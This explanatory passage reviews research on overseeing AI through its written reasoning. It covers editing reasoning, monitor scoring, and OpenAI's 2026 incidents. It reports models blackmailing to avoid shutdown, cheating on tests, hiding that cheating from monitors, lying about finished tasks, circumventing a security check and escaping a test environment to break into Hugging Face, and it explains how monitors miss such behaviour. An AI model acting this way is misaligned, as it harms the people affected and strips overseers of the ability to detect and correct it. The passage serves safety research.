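Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes when sentence Sᵢ stays in place, and p(A′) is the distribution when the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ instead and continues from it. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only the runs where the new sentence has a different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal nothing about the original. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

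D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σₐ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

The divergence is zero when the model's outcomes are equally likely with and without a given sentence. Suppose a model blackmails Kyle in 50% of runs with the sentence. If it blackmails him in 53% of runs without the sentence, the divergence is about 0.002, and if it does so in 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. A high score means that the sentence matters, but doesn't show whether it makes blackmail more or less likely.

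In the blackmail runs, this measure gave similar scores to every kind of sentence. Macar and colleagues attribute this to repetition, because the model often restates a removed idea a few sentences later. They therefore measure an idea's resilience, the number of times it reappears after being removed. After each rewrite, a program searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the count goes up by one and the model rewrites the text from that sentence onward. This repeats until there is no close match.

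A stricter importance measure then uses only the runs where the idea never comes back:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their score on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that blackmails in half its runs, that is a change of two to four percentage points, which is smaller than the difference chance would usually produce between two batches of 100 runs. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle that his affair will come out, scored higher and were harder to remove.

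*Thought Anchors* similarly reports that sentences that plan, express uncertainty or backtrack mattered more than sentences that recall a fact or carry out a calculation.

### Deleting the most alarming sentence

An overseer who read Alex's reasoning would probably want to delete the line about survival first. These results suggest that the model would then seldom write the line again but would still blackmail Kyle about as often as before, so the deletion would only remove a warning.

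Macar and colleagues conclude that sentences about self-preservation are more rationalisations after the fact than causes of the decision. Other details of their experiment support this conclusion. Their labeling rules counted a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's score. When they inserted sentences about self-preservation, the blackmail rate barely changed.

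The result only concerns sentences written in the reasoning, though, and a motive can influence a model without being written there. Every run still began with emails announcing the wipe, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have blackmailed Kyle without a threat to their existence. The text before the deleted sentence also stayed in place and may already have contained the same idea. The researchers call the result a null finding, not definitive evidence, and it comes from a single scenario.

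Deleting the plan looks more promising, but the high score for planning sentences is partly a product of the method. The stricter measure keeps only the runs where nothing like the original plan appears later. A model that goes on to blackmail Kyle will nearly always write down a plan to do so, so leaving out those runs also leaves out much of the blackmail. This doesn't prove that removing one planning sentence would have prevented it. (The same filter makes the result for self-preservation more convincing, because even the runs that never returned to the subject ended in blackmail about as often.)

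An overseer could still apply the filter by having the model regenerate its reasoning until it contains no blackmail plan. This may well work, but it is close to rejecting bad runs and trying again. The overseer has to recognise the plan each time it reappears, however the model words it.

### A bias with no sentence to delete

Sometimes the reasoning contains no alarming sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

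They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, and had it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. In most cases, the share of hinted answers rose gradually over the whole text. If a single step had caused the bias, the share would have jumped when that step was added.

In the causal diagram, the hint is part of the prompt (X), and this experiment isolates the hint's influence through the reasoning (M). The reasoning text passed on the hint's bias even though no sentence mentioned the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly alters many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. An overseer who deletes the hint from the prompt halfway through will not undo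 its effect on what the model has already written.

This happens less often than the 40 questions suggest, because the researchers selected cases where the hint worked. They cite earlier research in which such hints left the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time.

A second experiment examined racial and gender bias in hiring. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied from run to run. They grouped the sentences in its reasoning by meaning and measured how the chance of an interview shifted after the model wrote a sentence from each group.

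No group of sentences changed the chance of an interview by more than 7.5 percentage points. The largest increase came from reminders that the decision was only whether to interview the candidate. The largest decrease came from mentions that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish. "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview on four of the eight résumés, even though it sounds like a reason for rejection. Overseers who deleted sentences based on how they sounded would sometimes push the decision the wrong way.

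The experiment also shows why reading the reasoning is not enough to tell which sentences to edit. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, yet adding it to the reasoning had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already settled the decision. On average, differences in which kinds of sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the effect of changing the name from a white man's to a Black woman's. That estimate comes from a regression on ordinary runs, not an intervention, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the bias passes through the written reasoning, but in many small steps, so editing one of them would change little.

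### Choosing the model's own words

An overseer can also steer by resampling. Macar and colleagues tested this on the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing, aiming to add a restraining thought to the reasoning, such as a doubt, an ethical concern or an alternative course of action.

Researchers made off-policy edits by inserting sentences that they had written themselves, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in another context. They made on-policy edits by having the model write many possible next sentences at a chosen point in its reasoning and keeping those that expressed the thought they wanted. The off-policy edits mostly had effects near zero on the final outcome. The on-policy edits had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely.

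The researchers also recorded what the model did immediately after each new sentence. It could ignore the sentence, acknowledge it but keep its plan, or change its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
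| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Selected from the model's own continuations | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, a sentence written by the researchers changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as a selected one, and the two differed greatly only in their effect on the final outcome. The model probably took up the new thought briefly, then returned to its old plan, much as models in other experiments recovered from planted errors. The labels cover only the next 128 characters, so they can't show when this happened. Still, an overseer who sees the model react to an edit shouldn't assume the edit will change the final outcome.

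The model responds to identical text in the same way whoever wrote it, so the selected sentences must work better because of their content and their fit with the surrounding text. In one run, the model was considering whether another person might have Kyle's passcode, and the selected sentence was "However, that's speculative." The model then turned to writing to the board about the risks of shutting Alex down. A general "But I'm not sure", inserted at a similar point, had no effect. The researchers also had an AI agent write sentences using the probabilities that the model assigned to them, but these still had less effect than the selected ones.

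Selection may not have this advantage on every kind of task. On mathematics problems, the researchers' own sentences changed the model's approach 64.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for sentences selected from the model's continuations. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Selection also works only if the model sometimes generates the wanted thought at that point. If none of its continuations expresses doubt, for example, the overseer cannot select one that does.

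### Why another comparison favoured inserted text

An informal comparison on three models found nearly the opposite. It measured how often the model's final behaviour was what the experimenters wanted in five settings, including blackmail and cheating on tests. Inserting prepared text at random positions generally worked best. Resampling had no effect in any setting, even when the experimenters allowed more interventions per run.

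"Resampling" here refers to two procedures. Macar and colleagues selected continuations that expressed a particular idea, whereas the program in the informal comparison only rejected unwanted wording. In the blackmail setting, the program looked for words such as "leverage" and "pressure", and when one appeared, it had the model rewrite that part, up to ten times, until the word was gone. This usually took one or two attempts. But the experimenters found that the model mostly expressed the same intention in other words, which fits the finding that plans are hard to remove.

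Another difference is that Macar and colleagues added one sentence and measured its effect, while the random method repeated its message about every tenth of the way through the reasoning. If a model tends to return to its old plan after a while, the effect of a single sentence will wear off, but a repeated message may steer it away again. The exact spacing of the messages made little difference in the blackmail setting.

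The content of the text probably matters too. Many of the sentences inserted in *Thought Branches* were vague, such as "Not sure" or "What's the best way to approach this?", and a model can answer that question and still choose blackmail. Prepared steering text can state the wanted behaviour outright, as the successful hints about Einstein did. Those hints were also off-policy, as were the opening sentences that increased refusals.

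The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A single off-policy sentence with a vague message does little, but a clear message can work if it comes early or often. Selecting the model's own words can work where rejecting particular words fails. Nobody has yet compared the best version of each method using the same target idea, number of interventions and measure of success.

These methods require different amounts of monitoring. Random insertion requires none, because the program adds its text whether or not the model is planning anything wrong. Replacing suspicious phrases with steering text depends on monitoring, and it did better only in the test-cheating setting. The trigger words there included "cheat" and the name of a file of expected outputs, which may indicate misconduct more reliably than "pressure" indicates blackmail. Selection requires many samples at each point, and Macar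 and colleagues consider their approach too computationally intensive at present for real-time monitoring.

### Training the model to respond

Developers can also train a model to be easier to steer. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) start from instructions about how to reason, such as thinking in Chinese but answering in English. Another program finds where the model first breaks the instruction and replaces the text there with a correction that averages fewer than two tokens. The model continues from there, and the program corrects it again whenever it slips. In their example, the model needs several corrections before it keeps to Chinese, and one more when it starts to write the answer in Chinese too.

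They then trained Qwen3-32B on these corrections alone. Its compliance with reasoning instructions on the ReasonIF benchmark rose from 13% to 97%. On kinds of instruction absent from training, compliance rose from 2% to only 34%, although a version trained on a fixed set of corrections reached 68%. Tiny edits can change how a model reasons, but these figures measure the form of the reasoning (M), and the method was not designed to change the model's conclusions (Y). Without the instructions, the trained model answered 95% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 96% before training.

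In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) give the overseer something more specific to act on by training a model to write special signals, called cues, as it reasons. The model writes an "answer" cue before its current best answer, which it states at the start and again whenever the answer changes. A "continue" or "stop" cue then shows whether the model will keep reasoning. A monitor can read these cues without interpreting the rest of the text, and can swap "continue" and "stop" to make the model go on or finish.

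To create the training examples, the researchers cut existing reasoning off after every step, had the model answer immediately, and inserted each new answer there. Prompting alone didn't produce the same behaviour, because ordinary models tend to stick to any answer already in the text. When an ordinary model received reasoning that was moving from one answer to a different one, it repeated the first answer 73% of the time. An overseer who writes a tentative answer into the reasoning could accidentally make the model stick to that answer.

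To test whether the cues control the model's behavior, Cui and colleagues swapped them at random points and checked whether the model did what the new cue indicated. AIME is a mathematics competition, Cookingworld is a text game about preparing meals, and Hazardworld is a grid where the model collects objects while avoiding forbidden tiles such as lava.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: "continue" | Qwen3-8B: "stop" | GLM-Z1-9B: "continue" | GLM-Z1-9B: "stop" |
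|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30.9% | 100% | 34.4% | 100% |
| Cookingworld | 84.0% | 55.0% | 75.5% | 63.5% |
| Hazardworld | 97.0% | 100% | 87.0% | 98.0% |

The monitor could reliably end the reasoning on AIME but usually couldn't prolong it. When the models did continue, Qwen3-8B never changed its answer and GLM-Z1-9B did so only 16% of the time. Forcing a model to think longer therefore gave an overseer almost no control over its answers to these problems. Cui and colleagues describe the cues as strong learned tendencies, not guarantees.

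The cues were more useful for finding alternatives the model had already considered. In Hazardworld, a rule-based monitor checked each action the model proposed while reasoning and stored the latest safe one. If the model ended on an unsafe action, the monitor substituted the safe one, or did nothing if there was none. More than 80% of the reasoning traces that ended on an unsafe action had included a safe one. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%, or from about 14 to 29 of the 30 test layouts.

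Here the overseer gains control by replacing the output, using the model's reasoning as a source of replacements. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the cues. Exceeding the limit on forbidden moves counts as failure, so a monitor that just blocked every unsafe move might also have raised the success rate, but the comparison doesn't include such a monitor.

The result also depends on a monitor that almost never makes a mistake. The rule-based monitor had an F1 score of 99.5% at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, in a world with a few kinds of tile and explicit rules about them. Cui and colleagues also trained a language model to do the same job without reasoning of its own. Its F1 score never exceeded 66% with the cues or 49% without them, and they considered it too unreliable to deploy.

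## How much can an overseer do by reading the reasoning and stopping the action?

An overseer who can't change a model's action by editing its reasoning may still be able to stop the action, because that only requires the reasoning to predict it. In the hiring experiment, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" nearly always came before a rejection but did almost nothing to cause it. An employer who wanted a person to review rejections could still use the sentence to find them.

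Controlling an output by editing the reasoning depends on how much the edit changes the probability of that output. Stopping a run depends on the probability that it will end badly given what the model has written, P(B = 1 | M = m), where B is 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one. The overseer stops the run if this probability is above a threshold, which they can lower when a bad output would do more harm.

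Reasoning that has no effect on the output can still partly predict it. Suppose a model cheats on 90% of its attempts at an impossible coding task and 1% of its attempts at an ordinary one, and mentions cheating only when the task is impossible. An overseer who reads the reasoning can tell which task is risky, even if the mention doesn't influence what the model does. But in that case the overseer can't use the reasoning to predict which attempts at the impossible task will be honest. When the model starts to write its output, two runs on the same prompt differ only in their reasoning. If the reasoning has no effect, the model is equally likely to cheat in both.

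A monitor can tell such runs apart only if some part of the reasoning affects the output. This is much less than control requires, because the influence can be spread across many sentences, as it was in the hiring decisions, and the monitor doesn't have to identify which sentence to change or predict the effect of changing it.

### Three kinds of test

Guan, Wang and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of how well monitors can oversee a model by reading its reasoning, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025. They stress that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't read French gets no information from reasoning written in French, even if the text accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

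Researchers need to know the right answer to score a monitor. The study uses three kinds of test to get that answer, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. A simple version adds a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor indicated answer D. More realistic versions add a patient's self-diagnosis to a medical case, or the user's opinion to a story about a personal quarrel. The researchers tell the monitor that the model saw the added text even when it didn't, so the monitor can't score well just by noticing whether the text was there.

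Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) that travels 1,000 metres in an average lifetime. Experts listed three acceptable methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find it in the reasoning.

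Outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor can detect something that researchers can check in the output. For example, researchers give a model a coding task that nobody can solve honestly. If the model's program passes the task's tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should flag the cheating. These tests are the closest of the three kinds to an overseer's decision to stop a run, because they concern what the model did, while the other two concern how or why.

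### Scoring the monitor

Guan and colleagues score monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good runs that it does not flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two rates. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0.

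More common measures, such as F1, depend on how often the model misbehaves, which makes models hard to compare. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad runs and 99% of good ones has an F1 score of 0.99 if half of all runs are bad. If only one in a hundred is bad, half of the monitor's flags are false alarms and its F1 falls to about 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

Guan and colleagues adjust the score for two of the three kinds of test. In a process test, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used a wrong method, since it may only have made an arithmetic mistake. They therefore set the true negative rate to 1, so these scores don't reflect false alarms.

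In an intervention test, nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks D 25% of the time without a hint. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint really caused 80 of every 85 of those answers. The researchers can see only the two totals, 25% and 85%, which prove that it caused at least

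(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

of them. They give a monitor full marks for true positives if it flags at least this share. In this example, a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get full marks, so these scores can flatter it.

The scores are also unreliable when the change to the prompt barely affects the model. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) released most of the datasets and a correction for this problem. They sample a model 30 times with the change and 30 times without. If the change has no real effect, chance will still make it look effective on about half of the problems, and the original method counted those. The new method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is large enough to count, and computes the score from the rest. This matters for a test of whether a monitor can tell when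 a model answers badly on purpose. Late in one model's training, the change to the prompt had almost no effect, and many of the model's wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes. The original scores had made the model seem harder to monitor at that stage, but the new method finds too few real cases there to give a score.

### Reading reasoning and reading actions

Guan and colleagues gave monitors either the reasoning alone, the actions alone (including the final answer), or everything. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did significantly better than monitors that saw only the actions, at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors that saw everything generally did best.

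The impossible coding tasks show why. A program that tricks its tests can look much like one that passes them legitimately, but in one run the model wrote in its reasoning that its trick was arguably cheating. Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute has since found action-only monitors significantly less reliable than reasoning-based ones for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. In 76% of the cases where that model continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it.

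OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a small one that reasons at length, which can often match it. The small model is easier to monitor but costs more to run and is sometimes slightly less capable. The paper calls this a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be chance.

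A monitor can also get more to read by asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The reasoning behind the model's reply helped the monitor more than the reply alone. Follow-up questions are useful for checking the original answer before releasing it, but they come too late if the model has already acted.

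Some behaviour was hard to detect even with the reasoning. Scores were very low on the personal quarrels, where the monitor had to tell whether the model was agreeing with the user to please them. In another test, the model's tools were broken, so it couldn't complete a task, and it sometimes lied that it had. This lie takes no planning, so the reasoning often gave no sign of it. In the other outcome-property tests, the only missed cases Guan and colleagues could find seemed to come from wrong labels.

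False alarms were a bigger problem in those tests. Some came from runs where a model tried to sabotage its work and failed. The test counted these as good runs, although an overseer would want to know about them. The researchers filtered out some of these cases, and they say false alarms have not been a major obstacle when they monitor OpenAI's own use of its coding agent.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be unusually good at monitoring other OpenAI models. The tests measure whether a monitor can recognise a bad run from a record of what a model wrote or did, but not whether it would do so before the damage was done.

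No single up-to-date score covers newer models. Guan and colleagues chart GPT-5.4's results separately for each kind of test, and only on the tests that OpenAI could release, so these results are not directly comparable with the 2025 averages. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model, its newest flagship, substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6. OpenAI adds in its safety overview for Astra that such models could evade its monitors, though most of the evidence comes from tests in which the models were told to do so. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that the 2025 results apply to a current model.

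### When the text is uninformative and when the monitor is

A monitor can miss a bad run because the reasoning contains no sign of it, or because the monitor doesn't recognise the sign. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much each can matter.

They begin with an ideal monitor that knows exactly how the model behaves and can judge any output perfectly. One version of it sees only the prompt and another also sees the reasoning. The difference in their accuracy, δ, is what the reasoning adds, and it has an upper limit:

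0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(B; M | X))

Here I(B; M | X) is mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning (M) reduces uncertainty about whether the output is bad (B) once the prompt (X) is known. If it is zero, the reasoning adds nothing, and improving the monitor will not help.

Reasoning can say a lot about the output and still be useless for monitoring. The information it carries about the output (Y) splits into two parts:

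I(Y; M | X) = I(B; M | X) + I(Y; M | B, X)

A model's reasoning can contain a lot of information about the output but none about whether the output is bad. For example, it might set out the structure of a program in detail without giving any sign of whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a link between reasoning and output is necessary for the reasoning to help an ideal monitor, but not sufficient.

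This limit applies only to the ideal monitor. In the invented case of the model that cheats on impossible tasks, an ideal monitor would learn nothing from a mention of cheating that has no effect on the output, because it would already know which tasks are risky. A real overseer, who doesn't know how the model tends to behave, would learn something from it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out any benefit from information being easier to find in the reasoning than elsewhere.

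Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons, and the paper limits their combined effect. If ε measures how far a real monitor's predictions are from the ideal monitor's, the loss of accuracy is at most √(2ε), and

ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error

The "information gap" measures how badly the monitor misjudges what the model will do after writing this reasoning, for instance because the model writes in a private code. The name is confusing, because it doesn't mean that the text lacks information. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor misjudges whether a given output is bad, even when it knows what the output is.

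Each problem has a different remedy. If the information isn't in the text, the overseer has to look elsewhere or change the model. If the monitor misreads the reasoning, the overseer can give it examples of the model's reasoning and outputs to learn from, or use a copy of the model as the monitor, which removes the information gap. If the monitor has poor judgment, it needs more capability, more time to think or clearer instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect poor judgment to be the main problem for current models, since these models have little ability to encode their reasoning.

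Reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be informative. Guan and colleagues point out that a model multiplying long numbers may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. The text isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it. They argue that faithfulness matters for monitoring only where an omission hides something the monitor needs.

### A jury with the answer key

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), gives a clear example of a monitor that had the information but couldn't use it. DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, checked code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer.

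On 59 new cases, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. The jury also scored below this kind of baseline on analyses by two larger models. In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that a program would set aside too little memory for text containing a null character, which marks the end of a string. The jury accepted this, but the memory was sufficient because every function involved stops at the first null character.

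A human expert who saw the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the original labels (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The jury's kappa with either the expert or the original labeler was only about 0.15. The material was evidently good enough for a person to use, so most of the problem was the jury's judgment.

Across the three models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. An overseer who stopped only the runs with that label would have let the other 30 through. That should worry an overseer more than the comparison of 42% with 53%, which makes the jury look worse than useless. A monitor that calls everything correct never catches a mistake, so its g-mean² is zero. The jury did slightly better than its baseline when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others, though the difference could be chance. With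 stricter instructions, the jury accepted almost nothing as correct.

Judging whether a security analysis is right is also harder than noticing that a model has written about cheating. The result is a reason for caution about using monitors to check difficult expert work, but it is weaker evidence of how well they detect openly stated intentions.

Li and colleagues use this case to separate four properties that people often confuse when they talk about readable reasoning.

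| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can the overseer see the reasoning? | Access to the text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the output? | Tests on the model's activations |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the network that drives the behaviour? | Interventions on particular parts |
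| Behavioral monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline |

In a second experiment, the prompt said that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and DeepSeek-14B sometimes switched to it. The monitor, GPT-5.4, correctly identified whether the model had switched in all 22 cases, while seven attempts to find a compact part of the network behind the switch failed. But the monitor also had the correct answer, and a rule that looked only at the model's final answer did equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

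Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should publish a short "licensing statement" with it. The statement lists the property claimed, the material examined (such as raw reasoning or a provider's summary of it), and each link in the argument from model to reasoning to output to monitor, marked as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if evidence supports every link it requires, not licensed if any of those links is unsupported, and conditionally licensed if none is unsupported but some are assumed.

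Their example is a university that wants to check whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority. Under the standard, the second experiment is enough evidence for the university to use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. The university can treat the answers as based on the written reasoning only conditionally, because nobody tested whether they are. It cannot present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. An overseer can therefore rely on a flag without evidence that the reasoning causes the answer, but would need that evidence before editing the reasoning.

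### Stopping and editing in 1,000 runs

Suppose a company runs a model 1,000 times, and 100 of the runs would end badly. The company has a good monitor, which catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so its g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. It flags 80 bad runs and 45 good ones.

The company can stop every flagged run or edit the reasoning and let the run continue. Suppose editing repairs 60% of the bad runs it is tried on and does not harm the wrongly flagged runs. Both assumptions are generous, and corrections to real mistakes have often succeeded much less than 60% of the time.

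| | No oversight | Stop flagged runs | Edit flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| Good outputs | 900 | 855 | 948 |
| Runs with no output | 0 | 125 | 0 |

Stopping leaves only the 20 bad runs that the monitor missed. Editing leaves those 20 and another 32 where the edit failed. With the same monitor, editing can match stopping on bad outputs only if every edit works.

But editing produces 93 more good outputs. If a run with no output is worth nothing, stopping is better only when a bad output does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a good output does good (93 divided by 32). A company would stop a model that might delete its customers' data, but might prefer to edit one that writes first drafts.

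When bad runs are rare, the monitor also halts more good runs for each bad one it catches, although g-mean² stays the same. In 10,000 runs with 10 bad ones, this monitor would catch 8 and halt about 500 good ones. Someone would have to check more than 60 false alarms for each bad run it caught. The overseer could raise the threshold for a flag, but the monitor would then miss more bad runs.

Stopping the action also leaves the original task undone. A hospital that withholds a wrong diagnosis protects the patient from it, but the patient still needs a diagnosis. A person can supply one, or the model can try again, but the flag doesn't include the right answer.

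An overseer can't stop an answer that has already reached its reader. A chat service can hold each answer until the monitor has finished, but this adds a delay. Agents that work through hundreds of steps are harder to stop in time, because each step can change files or contact other systems before a monitor has read the reasoning behind it. The overseer can make every step wait for approval, which is slow, or let the agent continue and accept that some actions will happen before the monitor flags them.

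### What OpenAI monitored and paused in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was more persistent than its predecessors and sometimes got around restrictions instead of stopping and returning to the user. In one case, it wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was circumventing a security check. OpenAI was monitoring this use, found the problem and paused access.

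OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user can therefore override a false alarm, but might also let the run continue when the problem is real.

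The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed earlier situations with them, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The post gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that the company has been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

A more serious incident happened the same month, when OpenAI models left their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its large training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company was not doing so in these evaluations.

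OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This supports the case for reading the reasoning, but it is the company's own estimate, made after the event. During the investigation, OpenAI also improved its monitors' ability to find these kinds of behaviour, so they may do better on this incident than on an unfamiliar one.

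Staff had other warnings. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. That alert did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An alert helps only if it reaches a person or program that can and will stop the run. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

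After the incident, OpenAI paused much more than one run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with possible internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says the cost and delay to its research were great.

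In the new monitoring system, simple detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

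OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour could pass before the activity is paused. That would have been fast enough in July if OpenAI's estimate of more than a day is right, but it is too slow for a model that can do damage in a few minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. This would remove the wait for a person, but every severe false alarm would then stop the work before anyone had checked it.

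## Will the reasoning stay informative as models and training change?

Faster alerts and automatic shutdown help only if the monitor has informative reasoning to read. Korbak and colleagues expected that it would, because models need to write out long reasoning and tend to reason aloud even when they don't need to. But both the need and the tendency can change. Developers can reward a model for reasoning that looks good, a model can become able to shape its reasoning text on request, and a stronger model or a new architecture may need less text to do the same work.

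### Training that rewards how the reasoning looks

Reinforcement learning scores each of a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a monitor's assessment of the reasoning counts towards the score, a model that cheats can raise its score by cheating less or by mentioning the cheating less in its reasoning.

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described training a model this way on coding tasks in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A little training improved the model's work and did not increase its cheating. With more training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning looked harmless and the monitor missed the cheating. This had much the same effect as deleting Alex's sentences about survival, which removed a warning and left the blackmail in place.

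OpenAI has since tried to avoid grading its models' reasoning, but has accidentally graded it several times. In 2026 it disclosed that some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models had exposed the reasoning to its graders, which are language models that score the record of each attempt. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. It still expects that enough grading of reasoning would degrade monitorability, and has kept its policy against the practice.

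The AI safety group Redwood Research saw a draft of OpenAI's account. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis, which rests on two findings. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on monitorability, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models.

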